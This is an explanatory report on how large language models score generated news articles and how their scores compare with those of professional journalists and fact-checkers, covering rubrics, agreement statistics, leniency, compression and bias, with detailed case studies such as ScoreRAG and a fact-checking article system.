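# Language models as judges of news-article quality, compared with professional journalists

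## How does a language model score a news article?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare texts. In news research, it mostly grades articles written by other models, on qualities such as accuracy, coherence, informativeness and professionalism. Researchers use LLM judges because they are fast and cheap. A judge can grade hundreds of articles in an hour, while a journalist needs time to read and check each one. However, its scores may not match those of professional raters (working journalists, editors, copy-editors and fact-checkers). Some studies also collect ratings from lay readers and crowdworkers, but agreement with them is not the same as agreement with professionals.

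Before LLM judges, researchers mostly scored generated text by counting the words it shared with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE is the usual metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) lists three drawbacks: a summary that conveys the same information in other words scores badly, factual errors go undetected, and good reference texts are expensive. Language models made the wording problem worse because they paraphrase freely. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports weak or negative correlations with human judgments on most of its datasets, both for ROUGE and for BLEU, a similar metric from machine translation. For single summaries, *References Matter* (2025) found little or no correlation, and less on text from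 LLMs than on text from older systems. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an overlap score also doesn't show a developer what to fix. An LLM judge can apply a criterion stated in plain words, work without a reference text, and write down reasons for its score.

### One score, step by step

In *ScoreRAG*, Lin and Tsai (2025) describe a system that retrieves past reports and uses them to write a new article in Chinese. To test whether its articles were better than those of a model working without retrieval, they asked experts to write a rubric, a set of criteria for each score. The rubric has four dimensions, or qualities, each scored separately from 1 to 5. For coherence, an article needs a clear timeline and all of who, what, when, where, why and how to get a 5. It gets a 3 if two of these are missing and a 1 if four or five are missing.

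The rubric goes into a prompt together with the article. Li and colleagues use a typical template, adapted from an earlier judge, with four parts: a description of the task, the text to be assessed, an optional reference answer, and the rubric, with a line for each score. The model is instructed to write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then a whole number from 1 to 5, and nothing else. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the score depends on the feedback the model has already written.

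Some judges produce a score without giving reasons. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, calculate the score from the model's probabilities, a method they take from an earlier judge called G-Eval. Just before the model answers, they look up how likely it is to print each digit from 1 to 5, then average the digits, weighted by those probabilities. If the probabilities are 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5, the score is 4.2, which they round to 4.

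Lin and Tsai then combine the scores into one figure, weighting accuracy and informativeness at 0.35 each, coherence at 0.2 and professionalism at 0.1. An article with 5 for coherence, 5 for professionalism, 4 for informativeness and 3 for accuracy scores 3.95. The system's score is the average over all fifty articles in their test.

Many studies also average over repeated runs, because the same judge can give the same text different scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judge models rate chatbot responses ten times each, with the usual amount of randomness. Even the most consistent models gave their own most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. Li and colleagues run their strongest judges three times and take a majority vote. However, Sunkavalli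 (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, collected over 100,000 scores of student essays and found that averaging repeated calls makes a score more stable but not more accurate. For example, if a judge consistently scores essays one point too high, averaging ten runs doesn't remove that error.

The wording of the prompt also matters, more for some models than for others. When Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the rubric's five levels, the correlation between the benchmark scores and those of a small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 0.66 to 0.51 on one test set. GPT-4o's correlation fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67.

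### Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison

In pointwise scoring, a language model gives one article a number on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, it reads two articles and picks the better one. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025) uses pairwise comparison to judge news articles on six dimensions, including factual consistency and journalistic style.

Pointwise scores tend to bunch at the high end because, as Girrbach and colleagues found, most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the better of two responses a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher one in 92.6%, so it tied more than four pairs in ten. A finer scale does not necessarily help. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports ties in 67% of pairs. When the judge in that study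 was asked to choose directly between texts it had scored the same, it nearly always picked one and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that its scores did not show.

That is a good argument for pairwise judging, but it does not hold everywhere. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, found pairwise judging consistently better. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that pointwise prompts with a few worked examples and probability-weighted scores did as well or better on all three of its datasets. A forced choice can also produce a winner when there is no clear difference in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored two sets of responses only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale, no more than chance would produce, but still picked winners when asked to compare them. On many questions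 the winner changed from run to run.

A model's choice between two articles can also depend on the order in which it sees them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off, and consistently so, with the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges (0.992). The standard precaution is to run every comparison twice, swapping the articles the second time.

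Even with every precaution, pairwise comparison only ranks articles against each other and doesn't measure how good each one is. If an editor would reject both articles, one still wins the comparison.

### Judging with and without a reference

A reference is material that the judge can check the text against: the source documents, a trusted article on the same event, or a correct answer. Whether it helps depends on the dimension being rated. Haldar and colleagues give their judge the original news article when it rates a summary's consistency, because checking whether a summary contradicts its source requires the source. They leave it out for fluency, which concerns only how the sentences are formed. A judge that rates accuracy without a reference can use only the text itself and what the model learned in training, which may include nothing about recent news.

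The best measurement of how much a reference helps comes from outside news. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had eleven open models choose between two responses to an instruction, showing each pair in both orders. With a standard prompt and no reference, the models picked the response that people preferred 72.3% of the time. With a reference answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and explicit instructions on how to use it, they reached 79.1%. Some of that gain comes from better instructions in general, because the models scored 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference. Adding a reference with little guidance helped less, and the models scored 74.0%. The judges also agreed with one another more often when they shared a reference. GPT-4o also improved with references, but only when people had written them.

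### What a professional rater brings

An editor who reads a generated article about a council budget may know that the council withdrew the budget last week, a fact no rubric contains. Lin and Tsai hired two journalists alongside their LLM judge because they expected experts to supply such context and a sense of news value that an automatic score might miss.

Professionals also have standards that nobody has fully written down. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes a workshop in which senior editors had to produce a standard for AI-written text. Beforehand, the organisers sent each editor twenty AI answers and had them pick three to edit, because they thought part of the standard could be found in how editors edit. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals, turned their answers into guidelines, and revised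 the guidelines until other experts could apply them consistently. Over the revisions, agreement between experts on what type of source an AI answer cites rose from 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Some of this can therefore go into a prompt once someone has put it into words. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared judges built on such guidelines with a frontier model that lacked them. The model without guidelines agreed far less with experts on every measure of source quality. Both studies come from Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, and both concern chatbot answers about politics, so they are only suggestive for news articles. Knowledge of the particular story is harder to write into a rubric because it changes with every article.

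Another way to judge a news piece is to ask whether it could be published. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), an editor sorted six short news videos, which two professional journalists had made with an AI tool, by how much editing they needed. Two needed major edits, two needed minor edits and two needed none. This judgment differs from an average of scores across dimensions, because one defamatory sentence can stop an article that would earn 4s and 5s for everything else. The study also shows that professionals can miss errors. The AI tool had introduced four of the six major errors, and the journalists had left them in. One video contained the phrase "training my own railings", which the journalist had assumed was a real expression because the AI had written it.

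### Offset, compression and halo

The offset is the judge's average score minus the professional raters' average score for the same articles. A positive offset is called leniency, and a negative one is called severity. The offset is specific to the judge and the rubric, and it can be calculated only from pointwise scores.

Compression means that the judge scores two systems closer together than professional raters do. Suppose journalists give one system an average of 4 and another an average of 2, while the judge gives them 4.5 and 4. The gap shrinks from 2 points to half a point. Subtracting a fixed number from all the judge's scores would not restore the gap, because the judge scores the good system 0.5 points higher than the journalists do and the poor one 2 points higher. A lenient judge on a five-point scale is prone to compression because it cannot give more than 5.

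Halo is the tendency of one general impression to pull the scores on all dimensions together. For example, an article that reads smoothly may get a high mark for accuracy that it doesn't deserve, as well as a fair one for coherence. People show halo too. In a well-known set of news summaries used by Haldar and colleagues, crowdworkers scored four criteria almost interchangeably, while experts, who were summarization researchers and not journalists, distinguished between them. Some correlation between dimensions is legitimate, because careful writers tend to be careful about everything, so halo is only the excess. One remedy is to ask about each dimension in a separate call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does by default. When Sunkavalli tried this on student essays with six cheaper models, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

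### Correlation, agreement and kappa

Suppose journalists score four articles 2, 3, 3 and 4. Judge A scores the same articles 3, 4, 4 and 5, and Judge B scores them 4, 3, 3 and 2.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | +1 | 0 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Kappa | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Pairwise agreement | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

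Correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves and Spearman's uses only their ranks. Judge A's correlation is perfect, although it never gives the same score as the journalists. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation is not evidence that a judge scores at the same level as the journalists. On Sunkavalli's essays, scored from 0 to 1000, twelve judges ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below them, yet all twelve had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56.

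Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge and the professional raters prefer the same article. Four articles make six pairs, and the journalists have a preference in five of them. Judge A agrees with the journalists on all five, so it is excellent for telling which article is better. But it is a bad judge for a publisher who accepts everything that scores 4 or more, because it would pass three articles where the journalists would pass one.

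Exact agreement, the share of identical scores, has the opposite weakness. It favours judge B, which ranks the articles in reverse order. It also rises when raters use one score for nearly everything. If the journalists and the judge each give a 4 to 90% of articles and a 3 to the rest, they will match on 82% of articles even when their choices are unrelated. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in safety ratings, where judges label almost everything "safe" and so appear to agree.

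Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. The journalists give a 3 half the time and judge A gives one a quarter of the time, so by chance they would agree on a 3 in one case out of eight. The same holds for a 4, so chance agreement is 0.25 and kappa is (0 − 0.25) / 0.75, or −0.33. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. Plain kappa counts a near miss as a complete miss, which is harsh on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and ranks the two judges more sensibly. The table uses the common version, which squares the distances between scores. For more than two raters, studies often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted in much the same way, or the intraclass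 correlation.

Norman and colleagues, who gathered about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, show most clearly how much the choice of statistic matters. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs, a judge that matched the human verdict 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. The gap between the two figures was 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. There are three possible verdicts (the first answer, the second, or a tie), and if chance agreement is one third, 85% should give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the 85% leaves out every pair that people had called a tie, whereas kappa appears to count them. On RewardBench, where each pair has a designated better answer and there are no ties, the average gap was about 10 points.

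## What do the scoring criteria ask for, and which can be read off the page?

A judge can match journalists only on the qualities its rubric names, and it can score those qualities reliably only if it has the evidence for them. Only some of that evidence is in the article. Lin and Tsai's rubric for generated news is useful to examine because a model and two journalists scored articles on it.

### The ScoreRAG rubric

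The rubric describes three of the five grades for each dimension:

| Dimension (weight) | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (0.2) | Covers who, what, when, where, why and how; clear timeline; logical transitions | Two of the six missing, or somewhat disjointed paragraphs | Four or five missing, confusing structure, inconsistent content or a flawed timeline |
| Professionalism (0.1) | Objective tone, fully in line with journalistic standards | Occasionally colloquial, or uneven in tone | Unprofessional tone or subjective bias |
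| Informativeness (0.35) | Rich detail, with background, causes, effects and key figures | Basic context, but no depth or key details | Surface description, minimal information |
| Accuracy (0.35) | All correct, with no hallucinations (invented details) or wrong assumptions | Minor errors or partial misunderstandings | Obvious inaccuracies or severe hallucinations |

The judge has to infer what grades 4 and 2 mean. This is fairly easy for coherence, since an article with one element missing falls between the descriptions of a 5 and a 3. It is harder for accuracy, because an article with one misspelt name is not entirely correct, but a 3 seems harsh. Two careful raters could reasonably grade it differently.

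With these weights, an article with 5 for coherence, 4 for professionalism, 4 for informativeness and 3 for accuracy gets

0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.35 × 3 = 3.85

A two-point drop in professionalism would lower an article's total by only 0.2, while the same drop in accuracy would lower it by 0.7. Lin and Tsai chose these weights because they built their system to reduce hallucinations and add background, and they expected professionalism to vary little between the systems they compared, though their journalists did see a clear difference in it. The weights suit that experiment, but a newsroom deciding what to publish would have little reason to adopt them.

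A weighted average also lets high scores on some criteria make up for a low score on another. An article with severe hallucinations that is perfect in every other respect scores 3.6. A short, accurate item in a professional tone, with two of the six elements missing and minimal information, scores 3.2, though most editors would prefer to publish it.

Invented detail can raise an article's score. Suppose a model adds a made-up paragraph of background to a thin article, and informativeness rises from 3 to 5, which adds 0.7 to the total. Lowering accuracy from 5 to 3 would cancel that gain, but the judge has to notice the invention first.

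The top grades for professionalism and accuracy mostly require an article to avoid bias, colloquial language and errors. A neutral rewrite of a police press release, with no added reporting, earns 5, 5, 3 and 5, for a total of 4.3, if it covers all six elements, contains no mistakes and gives only basic context. The rubric could reserve the 5 for something positive, such as a second independent source for the central claim, but it does not. Lin and Tsai remark that models tend to give high scores whenever there are no obvious errors.

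### Coherence and tone

Coherence is the criterion that a judge can come closest to scoring from the text alone. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of models that write in Russian, bars raters from lowering a journalistic text's coherence score for a factual error unless the error disrupts the logic. An article could still be coherent if it reported that a minister resigned in March and a successor took over in April, and both claims were false.

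ScoreRAG defines coherence more broadly. Its rubric counts a failure to explain why something happened as a fault of coherence, even in a well-organised article. The same omission can also lower the informativeness score. If two missing elements take both scores from 5 to 3, the total falls by 1.1. The two scores will therefore tend to move together because of how the rubric defines them, even without a halo effect in the judge.

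Some matters of style are just as easy to check. *LongWeave* (2025) tests news writing against individual rules of Associated Press (AP) style and gives the judge correct and incorrect examples of each. The judge needs only the article, the rule and a given statement. It looks for the statement in the article, copies out the matching words and decides whether they follow the rule.

Objectivity is harder to judge from the text alone than tone, although ScoreRAG puts both under the same heading. Goldfarb and colleagues asked experts what makes an AI answer about politics neutral. One failure the experts named is false equivalence, which means treating a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. Such an answer may be impeccably worded, so a judge can only spot the problem if it knows how strong the evidence is on each side. The experts also concluded that neutrality depends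 on the request as well as the answer, since a one-sided answer is appropriate when the model has been told to argue for one position. Similarly, a sentence that belongs in an opinion column may be out of place in a news report, so a judge has to know which kind of article it is reading.

Professionals may disagree even when all the evidence is on the page. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors mark faults in news articles and short answers to questions. In the articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. The editors agreed less about what was wrong. On Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, they scored highest for factuality, at 0.75, compared with 0.51 for coherence and 0.24 for tone. Kappa was no higher than 0.18 for any of the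 seven qualities, so measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Shaib and colleagues trust AC1 more here because the editors used the labels at different rates.

When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look for one kind of fault at a time in the news articles, it marked only 2% of the text that the copy-editors had marked for coherence and 3% of what they had marked for tone. So a model and a professional can judge an article differently even on criteria that can be assessed from the text.

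### Informativeness

To score informativeness, a judge has to notice what an article leaves out. ScoreRAG's rubric helps a little by listing background, causes, effects and key figures. A judge can check whether each of these is present, but cannot tell from the list whether the article includes the details that matter. For example, a report on a factory closure might give the plant's history, the reason for closing it and the number of jobs lost, but omit a public subsidy the owner accepted a year earlier. A reporter who had covered the subsidy would notice the omission, but the article would look complete to anyone who didn't know about it.

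Models are poor at finding omissions even when they have the full source. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what was missing from an edited document, and they did worse when there were fewer omissions. They did much better when a placeholder marked each omission, but nobody can add placeholders to a news article without already knowing where the gaps are.

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error in one of the notes, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. They gave eight designs of LLM judge the transcript of the consultation and checked how often each scored the flawed note lower, which would happen half the time by chance. The judges did so in 79 to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts,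 but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with omissions. Rewording the prompt and taking votes over several runs did not make the detection of omissions usable.

Detection improved, but was still modest, when Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the transcript and then check the note for each one, so that it looked for specific facts instead of searching for whatever was missing. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean ones, while another caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness may be particular to models.

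A transcript limits what a clinical note could contain, but a news article has no such limit, so the problem is probably worse for news. The findings still suggest that ScoreRAG's six questions are sensible, because a judge that looks for a "why" has something definite to find. They also suggest that a judge needs a list of the important facts about the event, drawn from other sources, before it can score informativeness as an editor would.

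Other rubrics include qualities that depend even more on outside knowledge. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* lists importance as one of its six dimensions, and *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) rates how forward-looking an article is. Importance in particular depends on what else happened that day and on what readers already know.

### Accuracy

Readers can sometimes tell from the text alone that an article is inaccurate, for example if it gives two different death tolls, but they can't confirm that it is accurate without checking other sources. One article that Shaib and colleagues used quotes a Princeton climate scientist comparing climate change to giving the weather steroids. All the copy-editors marked the attribution as inaccurate. A reader couldn't tell this from the sentence itself, because the scientist is real and a climate scientist might plausibly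 say such a thing. Shaib and colleagues relied on people to assess factuality because automatic checks are difficult without a reference text.

Judging accuracy also takes more steps than judging the other dimensions. In Goldfarb and colleagues' design, a system extracts the factual claims from an answer and then verifies each one. They had tested their judges for source quality and neutrality, but their factual-accuracy judge was at an earlier stage. ScoreRAG's single grade does not show how many claims the judge checked, so a 5 may mean that the judge confirmed every claim or merely that none looked wrong.

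Lay readers have much the same difficulty. In the DW interview *Recipients' ability to judge the quality of news is very limited*, the communication researcher Wolfgang Schweiger makes the assessment quoted in the title. If lay readers and a model both give an accurate-looking article high marks, their agreement is weak evidence that it is accurate.

### An earlier rubric for Chinese journalism

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *NewsBench*, took a different approach to professionalism. (Their benchmark shares its name with the later one by Wilde and colleagues but is otherwise unrelated.) Ten journalism students, supervised by a senior journalist, wrote 1,267 test items in Chinese, covering tasks such as writing headlines, summarising and polishing style. For the open-ended items, GPT-4 scored the answers. The rubric has four facets for writing:

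- language fluency, from 1 to 3
- logical coherence, from 1 to 3
- style alignment, from 1 to 3
- instruction fulfilment, 0 or 1.

The coherence score depends on the number of unclear places, with a 2 for up to three and a 1 for more than three. Style can't be judged entirely from the text, because a 3 requires the writing to be concise, easy to understand and accurate, and "accurate" here means true to the facts, without exaggeration or understatement. NewsBench has no separate facet for factuality, so it includes this requirement in the style score. GPT-4 had no outside evidence for judging factual accuracy, and Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the model's own knowledge can lead to mistakes.

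Six more facets, each scored as met or not met, cover safety: civil language, discrimination, privacy, social harm, journalistic ethics and illegal activities. To pass on social harm, a text should help maintain social stability and harmony and avoid unnecessary disputes. One test item describes a woman who was stabbed while protecting her roommate, and says the roommate's family later refused to speak to reporters. The models had to pick the least appropriate of four headlines. The expected answer was the headline about the risks of acting bravely, on the grounds that it would lead public opinion in the wrong direction. None of the eleven models chose it. An editor in another country might not have chosen it either, and might consider an investigation that provokes a dispute good journalism, so a judge that applied this facet faithfully would meet professional standards in one country but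 not in another.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of three human annotators. For writing, the annotators scored 200 answers on all four facets and agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha 0.92). GPT-4's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.815 with the annotators' average scores. For safety, alpha was 0.85 and the correlation was 0.625.

The annotators worked from the same instructions as GPT-4, so these figures show only that the model applies the rubric much as other people do, not that working journalists using their own standards would give the same scores. The scales may also have inflated the results for writing. The researchers seem to have pooled the four facets, since they report single figures. If so, raters who gave nearly everything top marks would appear to agree, because they would all give 3s on three facets and a 1 on the fourth.

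All eleven models scored well for writing. GPT-4's own answers averaged 2.44 out of 2.5, and the weakest model's averaged 2.18. On multiple-choice questions about writing, however, GPT-4 picked the right option from four only 46% of the time. One such question asks for the best edited version of a paragraph about smartphone sales, where the options differ in small points of wording. A judge needs to be able to recognise the best text, which is a different skill from writing an acceptable one.

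### Whose idea of professionalism?

When a rubric refers to "journalistic standards" without listing them, as ScoreRAG's does, the model has to supply them. *Going with the Mainstream* (Kang, Vos and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about which standards a model might supply. The researchers told GPT-4o to assume it was a journalist and gave it 39 questions from the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international survey of journalists' views on their role, their ethics and the nature of truth. They then compared its answers with those of 3,677 journalists in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

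To compare them, the researchers calculated how far the journalists' answers would have to move along the scale to match the model's. Overall, GPT-4o came closest to journalists who were politically centrist, worked full-time and had employers with a background in television. It was further from right-leaning journalists, part-timers and those without a degree. The differences were often small. In the UK, where a score of 1 would mean a perfect match, left-leaning journalists scored 0.80, centrists 0.77 and right-leaning journalists 0.75.

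The individual answers are more revealing. The survey asks how important various roles are in a journalist's work, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely):

| Role | GPT-4o | US average | UK average | German average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote peace and tolerance | 5 | 2.89 | 2.77 | 3.67 |
| Speak on behalf of the marginalized | 5 | 3.55 | 3.14 | 3.48 |
| Advocate for social change | 4 | 2.40 | 2.72 | 2.58 |
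| Support national development | 4 | 1.94 | 2.32 | 2.16 |
| Be a detached observer | 4 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 4.16 |
| Convey a positive image of political leaders | 1 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.28 |

GPT-4o rated 19 of the 24 roles as more important than journalists in any of the three countries did on average. Its mean rating was about 4.0, compared with 3.1 in the US, 3.0 in the UK and 3.3 in Germany. Like the journalists, it gave flattering politicians a low rating, but it rated nearly everything else much higher than they did. Its top rating for peace and tolerance is closer to NewsBench's standard of social harmony than to the views of the journalists surveyed.

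Kang and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched German journalists best overall, particularly on ethics. The match on roles makes sense because German journalists gave the highest ratings, but the match on ethics is hard to reconcile with the averages they publish. GPT-4o gave a 4 both to the statement that professional standards should apply except in extraordinary circumstances and to the statement that ethics should depend on the situation. The American averages, 3.66 and 2.94, were closer to those scores than the German averages, 2.51 and 2.40. The ranking of countries therefore warrants caution.

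Kang and colleagues tested one version of one model, and they do not claim that its survey answers predict how it would handle journalistic work. A model could rate advocacy highly in a survey and still mark an article down for it when the rubric requires an objective tone. But the study casts doubt on the common shortcut of telling the judge that it is an experienced journalist without specifying the standards it should apply. When the researchers told GPT-4o to respond as a journalist working in the US, it rated setting the political agenda a 5, while American journalists rated it 1.56 on average.

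## How much higher do models score than professionals?

In two studies of generated articles, an LLM judge scored every system higher than news professionals did, by an average of 0.5 to 1.3 points on the same five-point scale. Lin and Tsai's test of ScoreRAG used two journalists, and a study of fact-checking articles used professional fact-checkers. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, because both studies are small and the judge scored many more articles than the professionals did.

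### ScoreRAG

Lin and Tsai compared two ways of writing a news article in Traditional Chinese. In the first, called zero-shot, a language model writes the article without any sources. The other, ScoreRAG, first searches a database of 2.31 million news articles from January 2018 to June 2024. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rates each result's relevance to the topic three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and ScoreRAG discards results that average below 20. The model then summarises the remaining articles, giving more detail for the more relevant ones, and the new article is based on these summaries and cites them by number.

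The judge scored all fifty generated articles, and the two journalists scored ten each. These are the average totals, using the weights that favour accuracy and informativeness:

| | ScoreRAG | Zero-shot | Gap between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 4.64 | 4.34 | 0.30 |
| Journalists | 3.83 | 3.08 | 0.75 |
| Offset | +0.81 | +1.26 | |

The judge and the journalists both score ScoreRAG higher than the other system. The judge gives both systems higher scores than the journalists do, but the difference is larger for the weaker system, so the gap between the two systems is smaller. The judge's scores put the improvement from retrieval at 0.30 points, which is 40% of the improvement in the journalists' scores.

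From a perfect score of 5, the journalists deducted 1.17 points for ScoreRAG and 1.92 for zero-shot, while the judge deducted 0.36 and 0.66, about a third as much in each case. This pattern fits a judge that deducts less for the same faults, or detects only some of them, better than one that adds a fixed bonus to every article. With only two systems, though, the similar ratios could be a coincidence.

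Under the rubric, an article with a 4 for accuracy and 5s for everything else scores 4.65, almost exactly the judge's average for ScoreRAG. An article with 4s for accuracy and informativeness and 5s for the rest scores 4.30, close to the judge's zero-shot average of 4.34. The journalists' zero-shot average of 3.08 is close to the 3.10 that an article would score with a 4 for professionalism and 3s for everything else. A 3 means minor factual errors, missing key details and two of the six basic questions unanswered. Other combinations of grades give the same totals, but none would make an article scoring 4.34 similar to one scoring 3.08. An editor would expect to check the first lightly and do substantial reporting on the second.

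### ScoreRAG by dimension

Lin and Tsai also tested whether ScoreRAG's advantage on each dimension was statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good.

| Dimension | Judge | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Accuracy | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
| Professionalism | Moderate gain | p < 0.01 |
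| Coherence | Moderate gain | Gain, not reported as significant |

The journalists' p-values are as low as the judge's or lower, although the journalists scored far fewer articles. A smaller sample needs a larger or more consistent difference to reach the same p-value, so the journalists must have seen a much clearer difference between the systems than the judge did. This fits the compression in the totals. However, two people's ratings of the same article are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent produces p-values that are too low.

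The judge and the journalists differ most clearly on professionalism, where only the journalists' scores improved significantly. This may be because ScoreRAG's instructions tell the model to base every key fact on a source and to write "January 2024" instead of "last month". Journalists may count sourcing and exact dates as part of professional standards, while a judge that scores mainly on tone would rate both systems as acceptable. Because professionalism carries so little weight, most of the difference in the totals must come from other criteria.

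Lin and Tsai report that both the judge and the journalists scored ScoreRAG higher on coherence, the only dimension on which neither gain was significant.

The results are consistent with Lin and Tsai's view that models score generously unless they detect an obvious error. A model writing without sources is likely to leave out background and get details wrong in ways that still read well, and the judge was most lenient towards these articles. But a judge that avoided the lower half of the scale would produce similar averages. Lin and Tsai also note that individual scores were sometimes misaligned, which the averages hide. An offset of 0.81 could mean that the judge scores every article 0.81 points too high, or that it scores most articles correctly and a few several points too high.

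### What could distort the ScoreRAG comparison

The judge's averages cover fifty articles, while each journalist read only ten, so the journalists may have read worse ones by chance. This probably explains little of the offset for ScoreRAG, because the judge's scores for ScoreRAG's articles were so tightly clustered that the average for almost any ten would be well above the journalists' 3.83. The judge's scores for the zero-shot articles varied much more, so an unlucky selection could account for part of their 1.26 offset, and therefore for part of the compression.

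Even without labels, the journalists could also have recognised which articles came from ScoreRAG, the more elaborate system, because its articles contain numbered references and the zero-shot model had no sources to number. Journalists who noticed the references might have trusted those articles more. But the references also make the articles better by letting readers check the facts, so it is hard to say how much of the journalists' preference they should explain. The judge was also given the references, so they don't obviously account for the smaller gap in its scores.

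Lin and Tsai do not name the judge model. They name Llama 3.1 8B, but only for rating and summarising the retrieved articles. Without the judge's name, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly, tell whether the result reflects a weak or a strong model, or rule out that the same model both wrote and judged the articles.

### Fact-checking articles

*Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) is about articles that explain to the public why a claim is true, false or somewhere in between. Each system in the study receives a claim, the verdict and the evidence documents, and only has to write the article. The researchers first interviewed four experts from leading fact-checking organisations about what such an article needs. The experts wanted it to explain the claim's exact meaning, its origin and how the evidence leads to the verdict, and to include sources that readers can consult.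 One added that some organisations require the article to state why the claim was worth checking.

The researchers then built QRAFT, a system that divides the work among three language-model agents. A planner extracts the relevant evidence and proposes an outline, and a writer turns the outline into a draft. An editor then asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and draws up a list of edits. This review can be repeated up to five times. The researchers compared QRAFT with Vanilla-GPT, in which GPT-4o-mini writes the article from a single prompt, and with Storm, an existing system for writing Wikipedia-like articles, which they adapted to the task.

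The judge was Prometheus-2, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had tuned for scoring text against custom rubrics. It scored the systems' articles on 1,227 claims from fact-checking websites. The researchers and the fact-checkers together wrote a five-point rubric for each of four dimensions:

- relevance: whether the content fits the claim and the verdict
- comprehensibility: whether a reader with no background knowledge could follow the article
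- importance: whether the article explains why the claim is being checked
- evidence presentation: whether the article uses the evidence to argue for the verdict or merely summarises it.

For the human evaluation, the researchers collected twelve claims about climate change. Fact-checkers read four articles on each claim, one from each of the three systems and the original by a professional, and rated them without knowing which was which. Each cell below gives the judge's average, then the fact-checkers' average, then the offset:

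| Dimension | Vanilla-GPT | Storm | QRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.31 / 4.41 (−0.10) | 4.65 / 3.75 (+0.90) | 4.70 / 4.47 (+0.23) |
| Comprehensibility | 4.33 / 3.91 (+0.42) | 4.11 / 3.50 (+0.61) | 4.77 / 4.16 (+0.61) |
| Importance | 4.21 / 2.83 (+1.38) | 4.13 / 3.41 (+0.72) | 4.54 / 3.75 (+0.79) |
| Evidence presentation | 4.11 / 3.62 (+0.49) | 4.32 / 3.29 (+1.03) | 4.56 / 3.45 (+1.11) |

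The judge's average score was higher than the fact-checkers' in eleven of the twelve cells, and the difference across all twelve averaged 0.68 points. All of the judge's averages are at least 4.11, while nine of the fact-checkers' twelve are below 4.

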